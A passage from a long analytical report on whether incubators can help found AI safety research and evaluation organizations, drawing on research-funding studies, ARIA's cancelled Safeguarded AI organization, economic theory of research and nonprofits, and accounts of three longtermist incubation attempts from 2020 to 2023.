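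But the scientists in the study already had strong research records, whereas incubators often admit people who have never led a research project. A typical investigator already ran a laboratory and was close to tenure. On average, investigators had published 33 papers and received $1.5 million from the NIH. Universities had to nominate them, and the institute looked for a major discovery they had made without their former supervisors.

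A lenient first review is much riskier with untested founders. In the earlier selection example, only 24% of admitted founders could build an effective organization. Guaranteeing all of them five years of funding would put about three-quarters of the money into organizations that would never be effective, and remove much of the pressure to close them. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to less exceptional scientists. They also doubt that the institute's detailed feedback, which takes a lot of time from leading researchers, would stay as good in a much larger programme.

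### Early money without a programme

Better evidence on young organizations comes from US Department of Energy grants to small technology firms. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) used records of 7,436 applicant firms from 1983 to 2013. A first grant pays $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that a technology can function. The department provides no accelerator-style training, takes no ownership and doesn't monitor how firms spend the money.

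Officials rank the applicants in each contest, and a separate office decides how many will get grants. Because the officials don't know where the cutoff will fall, they can't easily push a favourite above it. Howell compared firms just above and below the cutoff, using the rankings available since 1995. A first grant had these effects:

| Outcome | Without a grant | With a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Later raised venture capital | 10% | 19% |
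| Earned revenue | 52% | 63% |

It also led to about three times as many patents within three years. The 2014 paper found no robust effect on survival, but NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a later summary of Howell's research, lists survival among the improvements.

Firms that won a first grant could apply for a second, much larger one, worth $1 million. The second grant had almost no measurable effect beyond a small gain in patents. Nearly 40% of first-round winners didn't apply for it, and many of those had already raised venture capital. The second round therefore attracted fewer of the most promising firms. Howell recommends using money from these later grants to fund more early ones.

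The government grants that Howell studied probably helped firms by paying for tests that showed investors their technology worked. Oscilla Power, for example, won a grant in May 2011 to test a wave-energy device and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Its chief executive said the test results had helped. The grants are less likely to have helped simply by impressing investors. Howell found that among firms with the same grant status, those that officials ranked higher did no better later, so a grant gave investors little reason to think a firm was good. This is also another case in which expert rankings failed to predict success.

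Santoleri et al. similarly found that the money itself explained most of the benefit of European research grants, and that the increase in later investment came mainly from firms that had patented something after the competition.

In Start-Up Chile, by contrast, cash and office space without schooling had no clear effect, though the estimate was imprecise. The energy firms also received nearly four times as much money and had a specific technical doubt to resolve. An alignment group may be in the same position if one good experiment would show whether its promising method works. A group still looking for its research question would probably gain less from the same grant.

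The energy study is a limited guide to AI safety. Half the firms were at least six years old, although the youngest gained the most. Investors could also judge a working device more easily than donors can judge an alignment result.

Fellowships for scientists who want to start companies combine early money with training. Activate, an American nonprofit, gives its fellows a stipend, business lessons and mentors. Activate's *Over Five Billion Reasons to Believe* (2026) reports that about 300 current and former fellows had started more than 235 ventures, which had raised over $5.5 billion. That averages about $23 million per venture, but a few very large investments could account for most of the total.

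Unlike Howell's estimates, Activate's total has no comparison group. The total can also only rise over time, even if newer cohorts do worse than older ones. Separate results for each cohort would be more informative.

### ARIA's plan for an AI safety organization

ARIA nearly funded a new AI safety organization built to its own specification. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to produce AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety, and the plan included a nonprofit to do the machine-learning research. ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months developing proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and opened the main competition to other teams.

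ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, would have given the winner £18 million for work in 2026 and 2027. It required a new or affiliated nonprofit in Britain with strong security and an independent board. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. They could use up to 40 pages on the organization's legal form, finances, governance and management, but only ten on the technical questions.

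ARIA cancelled the competition in the autumn of 2025 without choosing a winner. David Dalrymple, who directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon gain many of the abilities the new organization was supposed to develop, and that he would probably not have selected any team. When he told colleagues this, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once.

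The £18 million went to another part of the programme, which builds tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple, gives the same reason for the move in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026. She adds that governments had become less likely to agree soon on the kind of safety checks the original programme wanted to demonstrate. The programme therefore turned to other ways of protecting society from AI risks, starting with cybersecurity.

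In terms of the formula, ARIA decided that p₀q₀ had risen. If AI companies were going to develop the same abilities anyway, a new organization would add little, however well it did its job. Stopping before the award saved most of the money, so for ARIA this was a fast, cheap failure. It was harder on the applicants, who had spent months finding staff, donors and board members for an organization that would never open.

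The cancellation is poor evidence about whether a funder can build an effective AI safety organization, because ARIA never built one. It does show how quickly a detailed plan can become outdated. ARIA published the programme's original thesis in early 2024 and dropped this part of it less than two years later. Convergent's organizations last three to seven years, and the benefits of Howard Hughes funding took at least four years to appear. Over that time, progress in AI is less likely to make a new microscope pointless than to make an AI safety plan obsolete.

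A funder could respond by specifying less. Howell and colleagues found some support for this in US Air Force research contests. Some contests asked for a precisely defined technology, while others let firms propose anything they thought the Air Force could use. Winning an open contest made a firm more likely to raise venture capital and to have its technology adopted by the military, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on either. Open contests attracted different firms, but they also worked better among firms that had entered both kinds.

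An organization built around a strong research team could also have changed its plans as AI improved, much as ARIA did. Howard Hughes investigators are free to change their plans. ARIA's applicants could propose many research directions and expected to drop most of them, but the directions had to fit an agenda that ARIA had already chosen.

### What a three-month programme can supply

Several features recur in these research bodies. Nobody has compared similar organizations with and without each feature, so the features may partly reflect what wealthy funders can afford.

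| Feature | Where it appears | What a three-month programme can do |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced scientific leader | Howard Hughes laboratories, Convergent's organizations | Recruit one, but not train one from scratch |
| Core funding for years | Howard Hughes laboratories, Convergent's organizations | Introduce funders who might provide it |
| Shared equipment and engineers | Convergent's organizations | Arrange computing time and temporary technical help |
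| Freedom to change direction | Howard Hughes laboratories, open Air Force contests | Give a first grant without fixed tasks |
| Detailed expert criticism | Howard Hughes reviews and annual meetings | Provide a lot of it, then stop |
| Money for a first technical test | Energy Department grants | Pay for it if the test is short and cheap |

A scientific leader is the hardest part of a research organization to supply. Convergent's organizations have recruited people who had chaired university departments or helped found corporate research laboratories, but they still struggle to match technology companies' pay for some senior jobs. An AI safety incubator has to compete with AI companies for many of the same people. It can save senior researchers months of work on finance and hiring, which might persuade some of them to start an organization.

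Equipment is easier to share. Forest Neurotech used another company's ultrasound chip, which saved it months of development. In AI safety, the equivalent would be computing time or access to a company's unreleased models. An incubator could negotiate access for a whole cohort, but each team would need its own agreement to keep it after the programme.

Long-term funding depends on donors, who could commit to it before the programme starts. For example, they could pay ten teams £100,000 each to run one decisive experiment, and agree to give any team that passes a stated test £1 million a year for three years. If two teams passed, the experiments would cost £1 million and the later funding £6 million. Convergent wants a similar arrangement for its own projects, with just enough initial money to find out whether a full organization is practical. This approach would work only where a short experiment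 can separate good ideas from bad ones.

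## How research and evaluation work differs from building products

Much of an accelerator's advice is about customers, but an alignment group usually has none, because donors pay for its research and other people use it. Economists and legal scholars have studied similar arrangements in industrial research, schools and hospitals. Their theories help show which parts of an accelerator would still work for such a group.

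### Why nobody can put a price on a safety result

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes a basic problem with selling information. Buyers can't know what it is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Suppose an alignment group finds a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. An AI company can't judge the method without seeing how it works, but once its engineers know how it works, they can build their own version.

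Patents solve only part of this problem. In Arrow's example, tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge people who use the metal, but it would be hard to charge another inventor who learns of the result and tests related metals. Alignment results are often useful in the same way, as leads for further research. After Evans and his colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic could study it further without paying his group.

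Free copying is good for safety, because a price would deter some companies from using a method that protects everyone. But it leaves the group that developed the method with nothing to sell. Arrow concluded that markets spend too little on research, especially basic research, whose results are useful mainly for doing more research.

Richard Nelson had published a similar analysis in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, he still thought the results of basic research should be public, because nobody can predict which inventions they will make possible. He had been partly wrong about patents, since some people do patent basic research, and he thought this had caused problems.

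These arguments support paying for alignment research, but they don't show that new organizations should do it. Arrow himself thought individual talent mattered much more than the firm, and suggested research contracts with individuals, who could rent the equipment they needed. An incubator therefore has to achieve more than a grant to the same researchers would. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, by Apollo's founder, responds that few people can work alone for long. People with families or established careers rarely accept the insecurity of independent research, and many do better work in a team.

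### Donors who can't check what they pay for

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed that nonprofits exist because of "contract failure", which happens when buyers can't tell whether they got what they paid for. Hwang and Lund (2025) describe one of his main examples, the nursing home. Patients may be too frail to judge their care or complain about it, and an insurer often pays the bill. The owner of a for-profit home could cut corners and keep the savings. A nonprofit has no owners who can take the profits, so it has less reason to cheat.

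Someone who donates to alignment research is in a similar position to the insurer. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure helps explain nonprofits that serve donors but not those that serve customers. If so, contract failure should explain alignment groups better than it explains hospitals.

However, nonprofit managers can still do easy work or pay themselves too much, even though they can't take profits. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that nonprofit status isn't a reliable sign of quality, because untrustworthy organizations can adopt it at least as cheaply as trustworthy ones. The argument is about ordinary consumers, who know less than most large donors, but donors also have trouble judging research.

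A badly run nonprofit also has no shareholders to replace its managers. Hwang and Lund note that American state attorneys general, who officially supervise nonprofits, generally lack the resources to watch them closely, and that donors may not watch closely enough either. They think a strong sense of purpose can partly make up for this by giving managers a clear direction and encouraging other people to hold them to it. In an alignment group, staff who care about safety might object if their director began chasing easy publications. But even dedicated people can spend years on a method without realizing that it doesn't work. An incubator could help by finding each group a board member who understands the research and has no stake in it.

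### Rewarding what can be counted

Funders and incubators that try to solve the problem by rewarding results they can measure, such as papers or software downloads, can do worse than if they offered no reward at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and writing to concentrate on what the tests covered, and one teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers.

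In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. Let t be the list of efforts, C(t) their cost to the worker and B(t) their benefit to the employer. The employer may not observe B(t), and sees only imperfect measures of performance, x = μ(t) + ε, where ε is random error. Pay is αᵀx + β, in which α lists the reward for each measure and β is a fixed salary. The employer chooses α to maximize

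B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα.

The last term is the cost of making the worker's pay depend on luck. It grows with the worker's dislike of risk (r) and the variance of the errors (Σ).

The worker chooses t to maximize αᵀμ(t) − C(t), which doesn't include B(t). Rewarding one task therefore draws effort away from the others, however valuable they are. If an important task can't be measured and competes with the rest for the worker's attention, the best choice of α can be zero, which means paying a fixed salary.

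Suppose an alignment group has ten weeks to divide between running experiments and checking them, and the value of its work is the number of weeks spent running experiments multiplied by the number spent checking them. An even split gives a value of 5 × 5 = 25. If a funder rewards only the number of experiments, the group might spend nine weeks running them and one week checking. It would then report 80% more experiments, but the value of its work would fall to 9.

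Renewable grants can have the same effect even if nobody thinks of them as performance pay. A group that needs a visible result within a year to get its next grant has a strong reason to choose a project that will produce one. Longer funding weakens this incentive, as does choosing founders who share the funder's aims. In the model, no reward is necessary if the two sides have identical aims. An incubator therefore has a good reason to ask why applicants care about AI safety, although sincere founders may still be bad at research.

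### What still works for a research team

The table compares how an accelerator's main functions would work for three kinds of organization. These are judgments based on the theory and a few founders' experience, since nobody has tested each function separately on AI safety groups.

| Function | Startup | Alignment group | Evaluation organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer feedback | Sales show whether people want the product | Weak, because users rarely pay and the worst problems may lie in the future | Useful, but the company under test may want an easy test |
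| Mentoring | Experienced founders recognize common mistakes | Useful for management, but research needs specialists | Useful if mentors know how tests of AI models go wrong |
| Peer pressure | Regular targets speed up work | May produce more visible results and less checking | Helps with deadlines, with the same risk |
| Co-founder matching | Combines technical and business skills | Probably works about as well | Probably works about as well |
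| Investor introductions | Many investors judge the startup separately | Few donors, who may rely on the same experts | Donors and clients, but clients can threaten independence |
| Push to quit or change course | Poor sales give a reason | Hard to time without a decisive experiment | Easier, because lack of access or users is obvious |

Customer feedback is the hardest function to replace. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, an AI safety startup that went through Y Combinator, writes in *AI Safety as a YC Startup* that founders can't easily tell whether they have made something people want when the problem they are solving is still years away. A reader addressed as Joe made a broader objection in the comments on Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubation Program*, which announced a pilot planned for 2024. Joe wrote that direct feedback on the most important kinds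 of progress is "sparse-to-non-existent". An incubator therefore has to rely on indirect signs, and the most obvious ones are already used by everybody else.

Use by other researchers is probably the best available substitute for sales as a test of research. If another laboratory repeats an experiment and builds on it, the result has passed a test that the original researchers didn't control. This takes longer than a sale, and researchers can also repeat each other's mistakes when an idea is fashionable.

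Ambitious Impact has declined to work on AI despite many offers of funding. In *Why isn't there a Charity Entrepreneurship program for AI*, a staff member explains that no one on the staff considered AI the most important cause, for reasons close to "epistemic scepticism", or doubt about how much anyone can know. The refusal therefore reflects the organization's view of AI as a cause more than any evidence that incubation fails for AI safety groups.

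**Mentoring** carries over in part. A lawyer or an experienced manager can help an alignment group with contracts and hiring, but only someone who knows the field can tell when an experiment doesn't test what its designers think it does. The Apollo founder points out that many people who could give technical advice have well-paid jobs at big AI companies and little reason to spend time on newcomers. Petersson says that most of Y Combinator's advice is public, and values its community more. Andon Labs found its first big customer through AI safety contacts and its second through the Y Combinator community.

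Peer pressure could do harm if teams compete to show progress. Joe objected to expecting a new group to have a detailed plan within months, because this favours familiar ideas. The Apollo founder thinks new groups can spend a year repeating or extending other people's work while they develop their own ideas. Joe replied that they could also spend the time trying to understand the problem better. If a group has money for only six months, trying something unusual could put it out of business, so Joe suggested guaranteeing two years of funding.

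Petersson finds that AI safety companies share information much more freely than ordinary competitors, because they want the same outcome for the world. Alignment groups in a cohort could therefore still help each other by criticizing experiments in detail, which rival startups might refuse to do.

Co-founder matching has some support from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. They found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Two founders could divide the work this way, with one responsible for money and hiring and the other for research. The research founder would then have less reason to abandon a difficult question for something easier to report. This works only if funders also don't press the researcher for easily reported results, because both founders lose their jobs if the organization can't renew its grant.

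**Investor introductions** can lead a startup to dozens of investors, so one investor's bad judgment matters little. AI safety has far fewer funders. In a 2023 comment on the Apollo founder's essay, a senior officer at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder, said she was the only person there who focused mainly on technical safety grants. She also set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person to study or change careers, because new organizations often brought complications. Her team was hiring, so the staff shortage may have eased, but her concern about complications would still apply.

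Catalyze Impact has tried to widen the choice of funders with a group of donors who make early grants of about $50,000 to $300,000. According to its *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, donors see three to six proposals in each round and can choose for themselves which to fund or let independent experts decide.

Relying on experts should prevent some bad grants, but it also reduces the number of separate opinions. Suppose ten donors each have a 20% chance of recognizing an unusual but excellent idea. If they judge independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one will recognize it. If all ten follow one expert who has a 50% chance of recognizing it, the idea is much more likely to go unfunded. Independent donors would also fund more bad ideas, so which arrangement is better depends on whether missing a great idea is worse than funding several poor ones.

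Pitch days could also lead donors to favour the most optimistic research plans. In a comment published with Arrow's paper, the economist C. J. Hitch described a similar problem in how the US military chose new aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes and the Army Air Corps flew them. Later, companies submitted drawings with their own estimates of cost and performance. Hitch thought these estimates were too optimistic and that the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic ones. This risk is another reason for donors to pay for a small experiment first.

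**The push to quit** depends on evidence that an alignment group may not have. Fast failure helped business founders who could see that few people wanted their product. A research group with no results after a year may have a bad idea or a difficult one. The group can make it easier to decide whether to quit by writing down in advance which result would make it stop. Joe also thought that organizations rarely change their long-term direction unless their founders expected to do so from the start, which suggests that the programme should raise the subject with founders.

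### Evaluators depend on the companies they test

An evaluation organization is closer to an ordinary business, because AI companies and governments can tell it which tests they need. But there are few such users. Petersson says AI safety startups often sell to researchers or governments, and academic researchers have little money. Y Combinator tells founders to start with 100 enthusiastic users, but this advice assumes that many more will follow. Petersson recommends charging more, since buyers with no alternative will usually negotiate before they walk away.

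That approach is risky for an evaluator whose customer is the company it is testing. Governments and the public need an honest report most, while the company may prefer a favourable one. Even a nonprofit evaluator that charges nothing has to get access to the model, often before its release, and in most cases the company can refuse.

This can distort evaluators' findings even when they are all honest. Suppose there are ten honest evaluators, some stricter than others. If companies keep working only with the five most lenient, the survivors will be more lenient on average than the original ten, even though none changed its standards. An incubator that counted survival and revenue as success would then wrongly favour its more lenient graduates.

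Reputation works in the other direction, because a good report is worth little to a company if everyone knows the evaluator approves everything. A respected evaluator is also hard to replace, since few organizations can test the most capable models well. But these advantages protect the evaluator only if outsiders can tell a thorough test from a weak one, and often only other specialists can.

Companies would have less influence if someone else chose the evaluator and guaranteed its access. For example, a government could require every large developer to pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign the evaluators. Under the six AI companies' voluntary pledge, the companies hire their own evaluators, and a company that grants access voluntarily may be able to withdraw it.

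An incubator can have the same conflict of interest. If it negotiates access to unreleased models for a whole cohort, it needs the goodwill of companies that its graduates will later criticize. It should also be careful with the usual startup advice to find one big early customer. An evaluator that gets half its income from one company has a reason to soften its report on that company, because losing the contract would put it in financial trouble.

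### The case for safety companies

Some founders think these difficulties are a reason to start companies instead of nonprofits. Petersson argues that people will pay to solve AI safety problems once they begin to suffer from them, and that venture capital exists to fund such long-term bets. A technical person may also achieve more by founding a company than by joining a large AI lab, where the same work might have happened anyway. The Apollo founder adds that there are many more venture capital firms than donors, though a group that takes venture capital must eventually make a product.

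Revenue could also provide some of the feedback that research groups lack. Customers can say whether a company's software found a fault in their model, even though nobody can yet show that a company has solved alignment as a whole. A company that solves many such problems might learn something about harder ones, and it could keep working without asking donors for money every year.

Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons, expects a company to do good if it meets three conditions. Its profits must depend entirely on making AI safer, its founders need enough technical knowledge to influence how people deploy advanced AI, and it must not compete with the companies building that AI. The first condition is the hardest to meet. A firm that sells a tool for detecting dangerous behaviour should earn more from a better tool, but only if customers can tell that it is better. If a model behaves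 dangerously once in 10,000 conversations, a customer who tests the tool on 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous behaviour, so the test probably won't show whether the tool can detect it.

Critics worry that investors will push companies towards security products that are easy to sell. Apart Research's hackathon gives a small example. It asked for business ideas that would make AI safer and got 11 final entries from 101 sign-ups. The six that Apart described in most detail or singled out for praise included a system for verifying that people had written online content, a service that would help train robots, and a tool for building test environments for AI agents. Some of these could be useful, but none was a plan to find out why models deceive people. One team planned to offer rewards for solving safety problems, starting with less catastrophic risks to attract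 more participants. The organizers had asked for businesses, so the results don't show what the same people would have proposed to a donor.

Petersson accepts that growth can change a company's aims, since it becomes harder to hire only people who share them, and investors who care more about profit get a vote. But he thinks many people in AI safety worry about this too much. He describes impact as magnitude multiplied by direction, and believes they neglect magnitude. By this formula, a company with a magnitude of 20 and a direction of 0.2 does four times as much good as a small nonprofit with a magnitude of 1 and a direction of 1. But if investors change the company's direction to −0.2, it does four times as much harm as the nonprofit does good.

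Founders can try to protect their aims in the company's legal structure. A public benefit corporation is an American company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as investors' returns. Hwang and Lund doubt that a stated purpose is enough, because legal and cultural pressure usually leads managers back to profit. A stronger arrangement gives a nonprofit control of the company, as at the drug maker Novo Nordisk, where a foundation owns a minority of the shares but holds most of the votes. Catalyze Impact planned to help founders with charters, legal structures and vetting investors. Such protections may deter some investors, which would weaken the argument that companies can raise money more easily.

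Another objection is that large AI developers will build the same tools sooner, because they have more engineers and can use their newest models months before anyone else. Esben Kran, Apart Research's co-director, raised a similar point about the robot-training proposal. He said that if he ran a robotics company, he would treat that kind of training as a key asset, so an outside firm would have to show a significant improvement to win the work. In the formula from the first section, this means p₀q₀ is high. ARIA cancelled its planned safety organization for much the same reason.

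Developers do buy some safety work from outsiders. Kran mentions that OpenAI hired contractors to look for weaknesses in its models. A developer that builds a tool may also keep it to itself, while an independent company could sell it to every developer and to governments. A startup should be able to explain why a developer would not build its product, or why other users would still need it. Independent testing meets this standard better than most ideas, because a developer can't provide independent evidence about itself.

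The most serious failure would be a safety company that succeeds by making AI more dangerous. A commenter on Catalyze Impact's announcement claimed that all the leading AI laboratories began as attempts to found safety organizations. Another disagreed, pointing out that Anthropic had intended to build large models from the start and that DeepMind didn't seem to have begun as a safety organization. The Apollo founder gives the clearer example of OpenAI, which received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and then became one of the main developers of advanced AI.

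The same essay argued in 2023 that a group with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train models near the frontier, so most new organizations posed little risk of this kind. But a small group can still publish a method that helps others make AI more capable, and a successful company can raise far more than $50 million. One commenter suggested that an incubator keep the right to buy each organization for a billion dollars, so that founders would have less reason to make it worth more than that.

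### Would starting many organizations now help?

Joe's main objection applied to nonprofits and companies alike. He separated three claims that supporters of incubators often combine:

1. An ideal world would have many more AI safety organizations.
2. If many new ones start, the world will be better.
3. A programme that helps people start them will make the world better.

Joe accepted the first claim and answered "maybe" to the others. The case for an incubator depends on the third claim, which the first does little to support. A healthy field may have many organizations because it has many good ideas and experienced leaders. If so, creating more organizations would not supply the missing ideas and leaders.

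Joe also expected that if a programme made every kind of organization easier to start, it would mostly produce the easy kinds. These are likely to be groups doing work that is already popular, since founders can find skills and funding for it. He thought that one organization could have a hundred times the impact of another, and that some would do harm. If so, an incubator could do more good by helping one unusual group explain its idea to funders than by launching ten ordinary ones. He still considered the programme a good idea, and Catalyze Impact replied that some of his points were valid.

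Arrow's theory supports starting many groups, but similarly requires that they try different approaches. Early in a field, when nobody knows which approach will work, he recommends trying a wide variety and dropping the less promising ones as evidence comes in. Ten groups that extend the same popular method add little variety. An incubator could check for this overlap before each cohort by asking specialists which of the proposed projects other people are already doing.

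Readers of the Apollo founder's essay disagreed about whether new teams should be independent. One preferred new teams inside existing groups, arguing that every extra organization creates another chance of leaked information, conflict or accidental advances in AI capabilities. Another had once agreed but found that existing groups struggle to expand. Large organizations are harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistakes can damage the reputation of the rest.

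The Apollo founder expected failed groups to do little harm, but Joe worried about people who rush to start a mediocre organization when they could have built a great one with more time. An incubator could reduce that risk by letting participants leave without founding anything and return in a later cohort when they have a better idea.

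## Early attempts to incubate AI risk projects, 2020 to 2023

Ambitious Impact stayed out of AI, but others tried at least three times between 2020 and 2023 to incubate AI risk projects. Most of them were longtermists, people who care especially about dangers that could end or permanently damage humanity's long-term future, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. Technical AI safety was therefore only part of what they hoped to start.

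Almost everything known about these attempts comes from people who took part. Their accounts are unusually frank about costs and failures, and their numbers are probably accurate. Their explanations are less reliable, because someone who closes a programme can easily put too much blame on a lack of money or good founders and too little on their own mistakes. No outsider appears to have evaluated any of the three attempts, and there may have been others that nobody wrote about.

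### The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project

Jade Leung, Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan ran the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project from April 2020 to May 2021. With money from Open Philanthropy, they spent about $300,000 and two staff-years testing ways to help people start longtermist organizations.

In autumn 2020 they ran a ten-week, part-time fellowship for ten people, who arrived without fixed ideas and worked about 16 hours a week. It cost roughly $80,000, mostly for staff, and took about 1,300 hours of staff and advisers' time. One fellow dropped out, and the other nine formed two pairs and five one-person teams. All seven teams pitched. Five then applied to a panel of four funders for up to $100,000 each, and three got offers.

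| Offer | Purpose | Response |
|---|---|---|
| $53,000 for six months | Research into physical protections, such as cleaner air and preparation for nuclear war | Accepted |
| $30,000 for three months | Exploring ways to expand the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the best ways of doing good | Probably declined |
| $16,000 | A change of career, instead of the proposed venture | Probably declined |

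Only one person received funding as a result of the fellowship, and his project was unrelated to technical AI safety. The fellows liked the programme, but the funders didn't fully trust them to carry out their plans alone. The organizers later admitted that their enthusiasm for the fellows had given them blind spots.

In spring 2021 the organizers started from ideas instead. They took 15 ideas from existing lists, looked for a respected adviser for each, and approached about 50 possible founders. About a quarter applied, which showed that many people were willing to take on someone else's idea. But an adviser assessed candidates for only one idea. Some ideas stalled because advisers lost interest when they discussed the details. Others needed more research, or more support than the organizers could promise while their project's future was uncertain.

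Leung also advised three existing longtermist startups, which rated the sessions as very useful, but she stopped because she thought most of the discussions would have happened without her. The ratings alone would have made the advice look like a success, and few incubators report judgments like hers.

The project also produced the first figures on how scarce founders were. More than 250 current or potential longtermist founders answered a survey in June 2020, and fewer than 25 had a strong record in both longtermist work and entrepreneurship. After 40 interviews, the organizers still put the number of such people at one to three dozen. They had promoted the survey only moderately and thought they had missed many people. Experienced founders may also be too busy to answer surveys.

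The project closed mainly because nobody was left to run it. One organizer took another job, one went to graduate school, and the third didn't want to continue alone. One of them also doubted the programme's value. The organizers attributed their departures mostly to personal circumstances, but accepted that some of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising. They also weren't sure they had the right experience for it.

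### Was the project entrepreneurial enough?

An1lam, a commenter, thought the organizers had given up on entrepreneurship too easily. An1lam argued that they had emphasized research and strategic thinking, which effective altruists already do a lot of, and neglected the startup habit of trying things early and improving them. An1lam also thought it was a mistake to look for people with experience in both fields, because there would be less need for an incubator if many such people existed, and because most founders of successful organizations such as GiveWell had not founded one before.

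That last argument suffers from survivorship bias. Leung replied that the project had found few people ready to start something substantial immediately. She agreed that longtermists could learn from startups, but thought few longtermist ideas suited the usual startup method of finding paying customers and then growing quickly.

They also disagreed about the risk of doing harm. An ordinary startup that fails mostly loses its investors' money, whereas a badly run project on AI or dangerous diseases could make a catastrophe more likely. An1lam thought this worry was real but exaggerated, and that funders should judge whether their projects did good on average. Leung said she wanted founders to think carefully about possible harm, not to avoid every risky project.

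Another commenter pointed out that Dropbox's founders could become experts just by building their product, because nobody was yet an expert in storing files online. A newcomer to AI safety has more to learn from people already in the field, and can do more damage while learning.

A reader also asked whether larger grants would have persuaded more fellows to accept. An organizer replied that the panel had set aside over $300,000, so money hadn't limited the offers. The funders had offered small sums because they didn't know what the recipients would do.

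### Choosing founders for a data company

The second attempt began with a single idea, which was to supply alignment researchers with the human data they often need. People produce this data by writing text or judging a model's answers, and some of this work requires a lot of skill. In spring 2022 the Future Fund, a longtermist funder backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave prizes to Beth Barnes and Marc-Everin Carauleanu for suggestions about supplying such data. Barnes looked for founders at a London conference that April, and six interested people organized their own seven-week matching process.

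Patrick (2022), one of the six, describes how it worked. Each participant answered 50 questions about co-founding and discussed the answers with every other participant. They spent five weeks working online in 45-minute sessions, with a different partner each week, and then a weekend together in London. By the end, three people still wanted to found the company. Two of them preferred the third as a co-founder, and he chose one mainly because they had worked together before.

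Most of the earlier steps therefore had little influence on the final choice. Participants gave the 50 questions an average rating of 2.3 out of five, and the individual meetings in London 4.3. Several wished they had worked together on real tasks for the company. Siméon Campos, another participant, thought their big mistake was choosing founders before asking potential customers what they needed.

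The chosen pair, Matt and Rudolf, then interviewed about 15 alignment researchers, as they explain in *Why we’re not founding a human-data-for-alignment org*. Because people may politely praise a product they would never buy, the pair asked how much time and money the researchers had already spent on collecting data.

The need was real, and someone at OpenAI estimated that collecting data had taken about 60% of one team's effort. But much of the difficulty came from working with people, who are slower and less predictable than software, and a new supplier couldn't change that. Surge AI already offered a good service, and several large laboratories had or were building their own data teams. The pair found three possible first projects, but none seemed likely to lead to a large and useful organization.

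Matt and Rudolf also estimated that, even if the company did better than they expected, it would have about ten staff after five years, working on a handful of projects, perhaps one of which would not have happened without the company. They could have served the whole AI industry instead, but that would have meant competing with established firms and might have sped up the development of more capable AI.

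They gave up the idea after four to six weeks, and the Future Fund removed it from its list of suggested projects. Both already had grants and believed they could have raised enough for a first project, so they didn't stop for lack of money.

This is the clearest example of useful fast failure among the early attempts. It was possible because the pair could interview the people who would have used their product. Doing those interviews before six people spent seven weeks on matching would have saved even more time.

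### Three hundred ideas and one launch

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, made the third attempt. Its Existential Security Team had spent much of 2022 looking for very large longtermist projects. After FTX collapsed that November and donations became scarcer, the team turned to incubating smaller ones. Rethink Priorities (2023) aimed for the team to write five detailed proposals by the end of June 2023 and launch one project by the end of October, but acknowledged that the team lacked experience in launching projects and would depend on outside advice. In June the team decided to work only on AI.

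Ben Snodin, who led Rethink Priorities' incubation team, reported its results in personal reflections from December 2023. The team spent about 2.5 staff-years on incubation from April to December that year. It collected about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, looked for founders for four, and was about to launch one. It also spent about 0.4 staff-years running an AI advocacy project that came out of the same research.

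The team had scored ideas on criteria such as likely benefit, cost and risk of harm. Snodin later doubted that this was the best method, because the rankings were close to the staff's first impressions and the staff didn't yet understand the projects well. He would have preferred to learn more from the people who knew AI risk best.

In June, *Concrete projects for reducing existential risk* (Davidsen Buhl and Kraprayoon, 2023) listed the team's 20 favourite ideas. The five that seemed especially promising included better security at AI laboratories and help for people moving from AI capabilities research to safety. None of the five was a new group for alignment research or evaluations.

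The project the team launched was meant to prepare university students for careers in US AI policy. Its founders were Coby Joseph, who had started a university nonprofit, and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer who had worked at a software startup. They had not worked together before. According to Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*, they received $25,000 for a pilot, and Rethink Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 more for salaries and support. Renan Araujo, who awarded the $25,000, had belonged to the team that developed the idea and would help oversee the project. He disclosed this, but it means the grant wasn't an independent judgment of the project's quality.

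It is unclear what became of the project. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025* (2024) doesn't mention it by its original description, but does list a Vista Institute for AI Policy, which could be the same project under a new name. The list doesn't describe the institute's work or identify its founders.

Snodin estimated very roughly that five similar staff would launch two projects a year, scaling up from one launch in 2.5 staff-years. If launches happen at random at a steady rate, that single launch is compatible with a team of five launching anything from one project in 20 years to 11 a year.

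The staff could have done other useful work too. Snodin, now called Benedict Bruckamp, went on to work at the UK AI Security Institute and later worked on model evaluations for METR and SaferAI. An estimate of an incubator's benefit should subtract the value of what its staff and founders would otherwise have done.

### Why Rethink Priorities stopped

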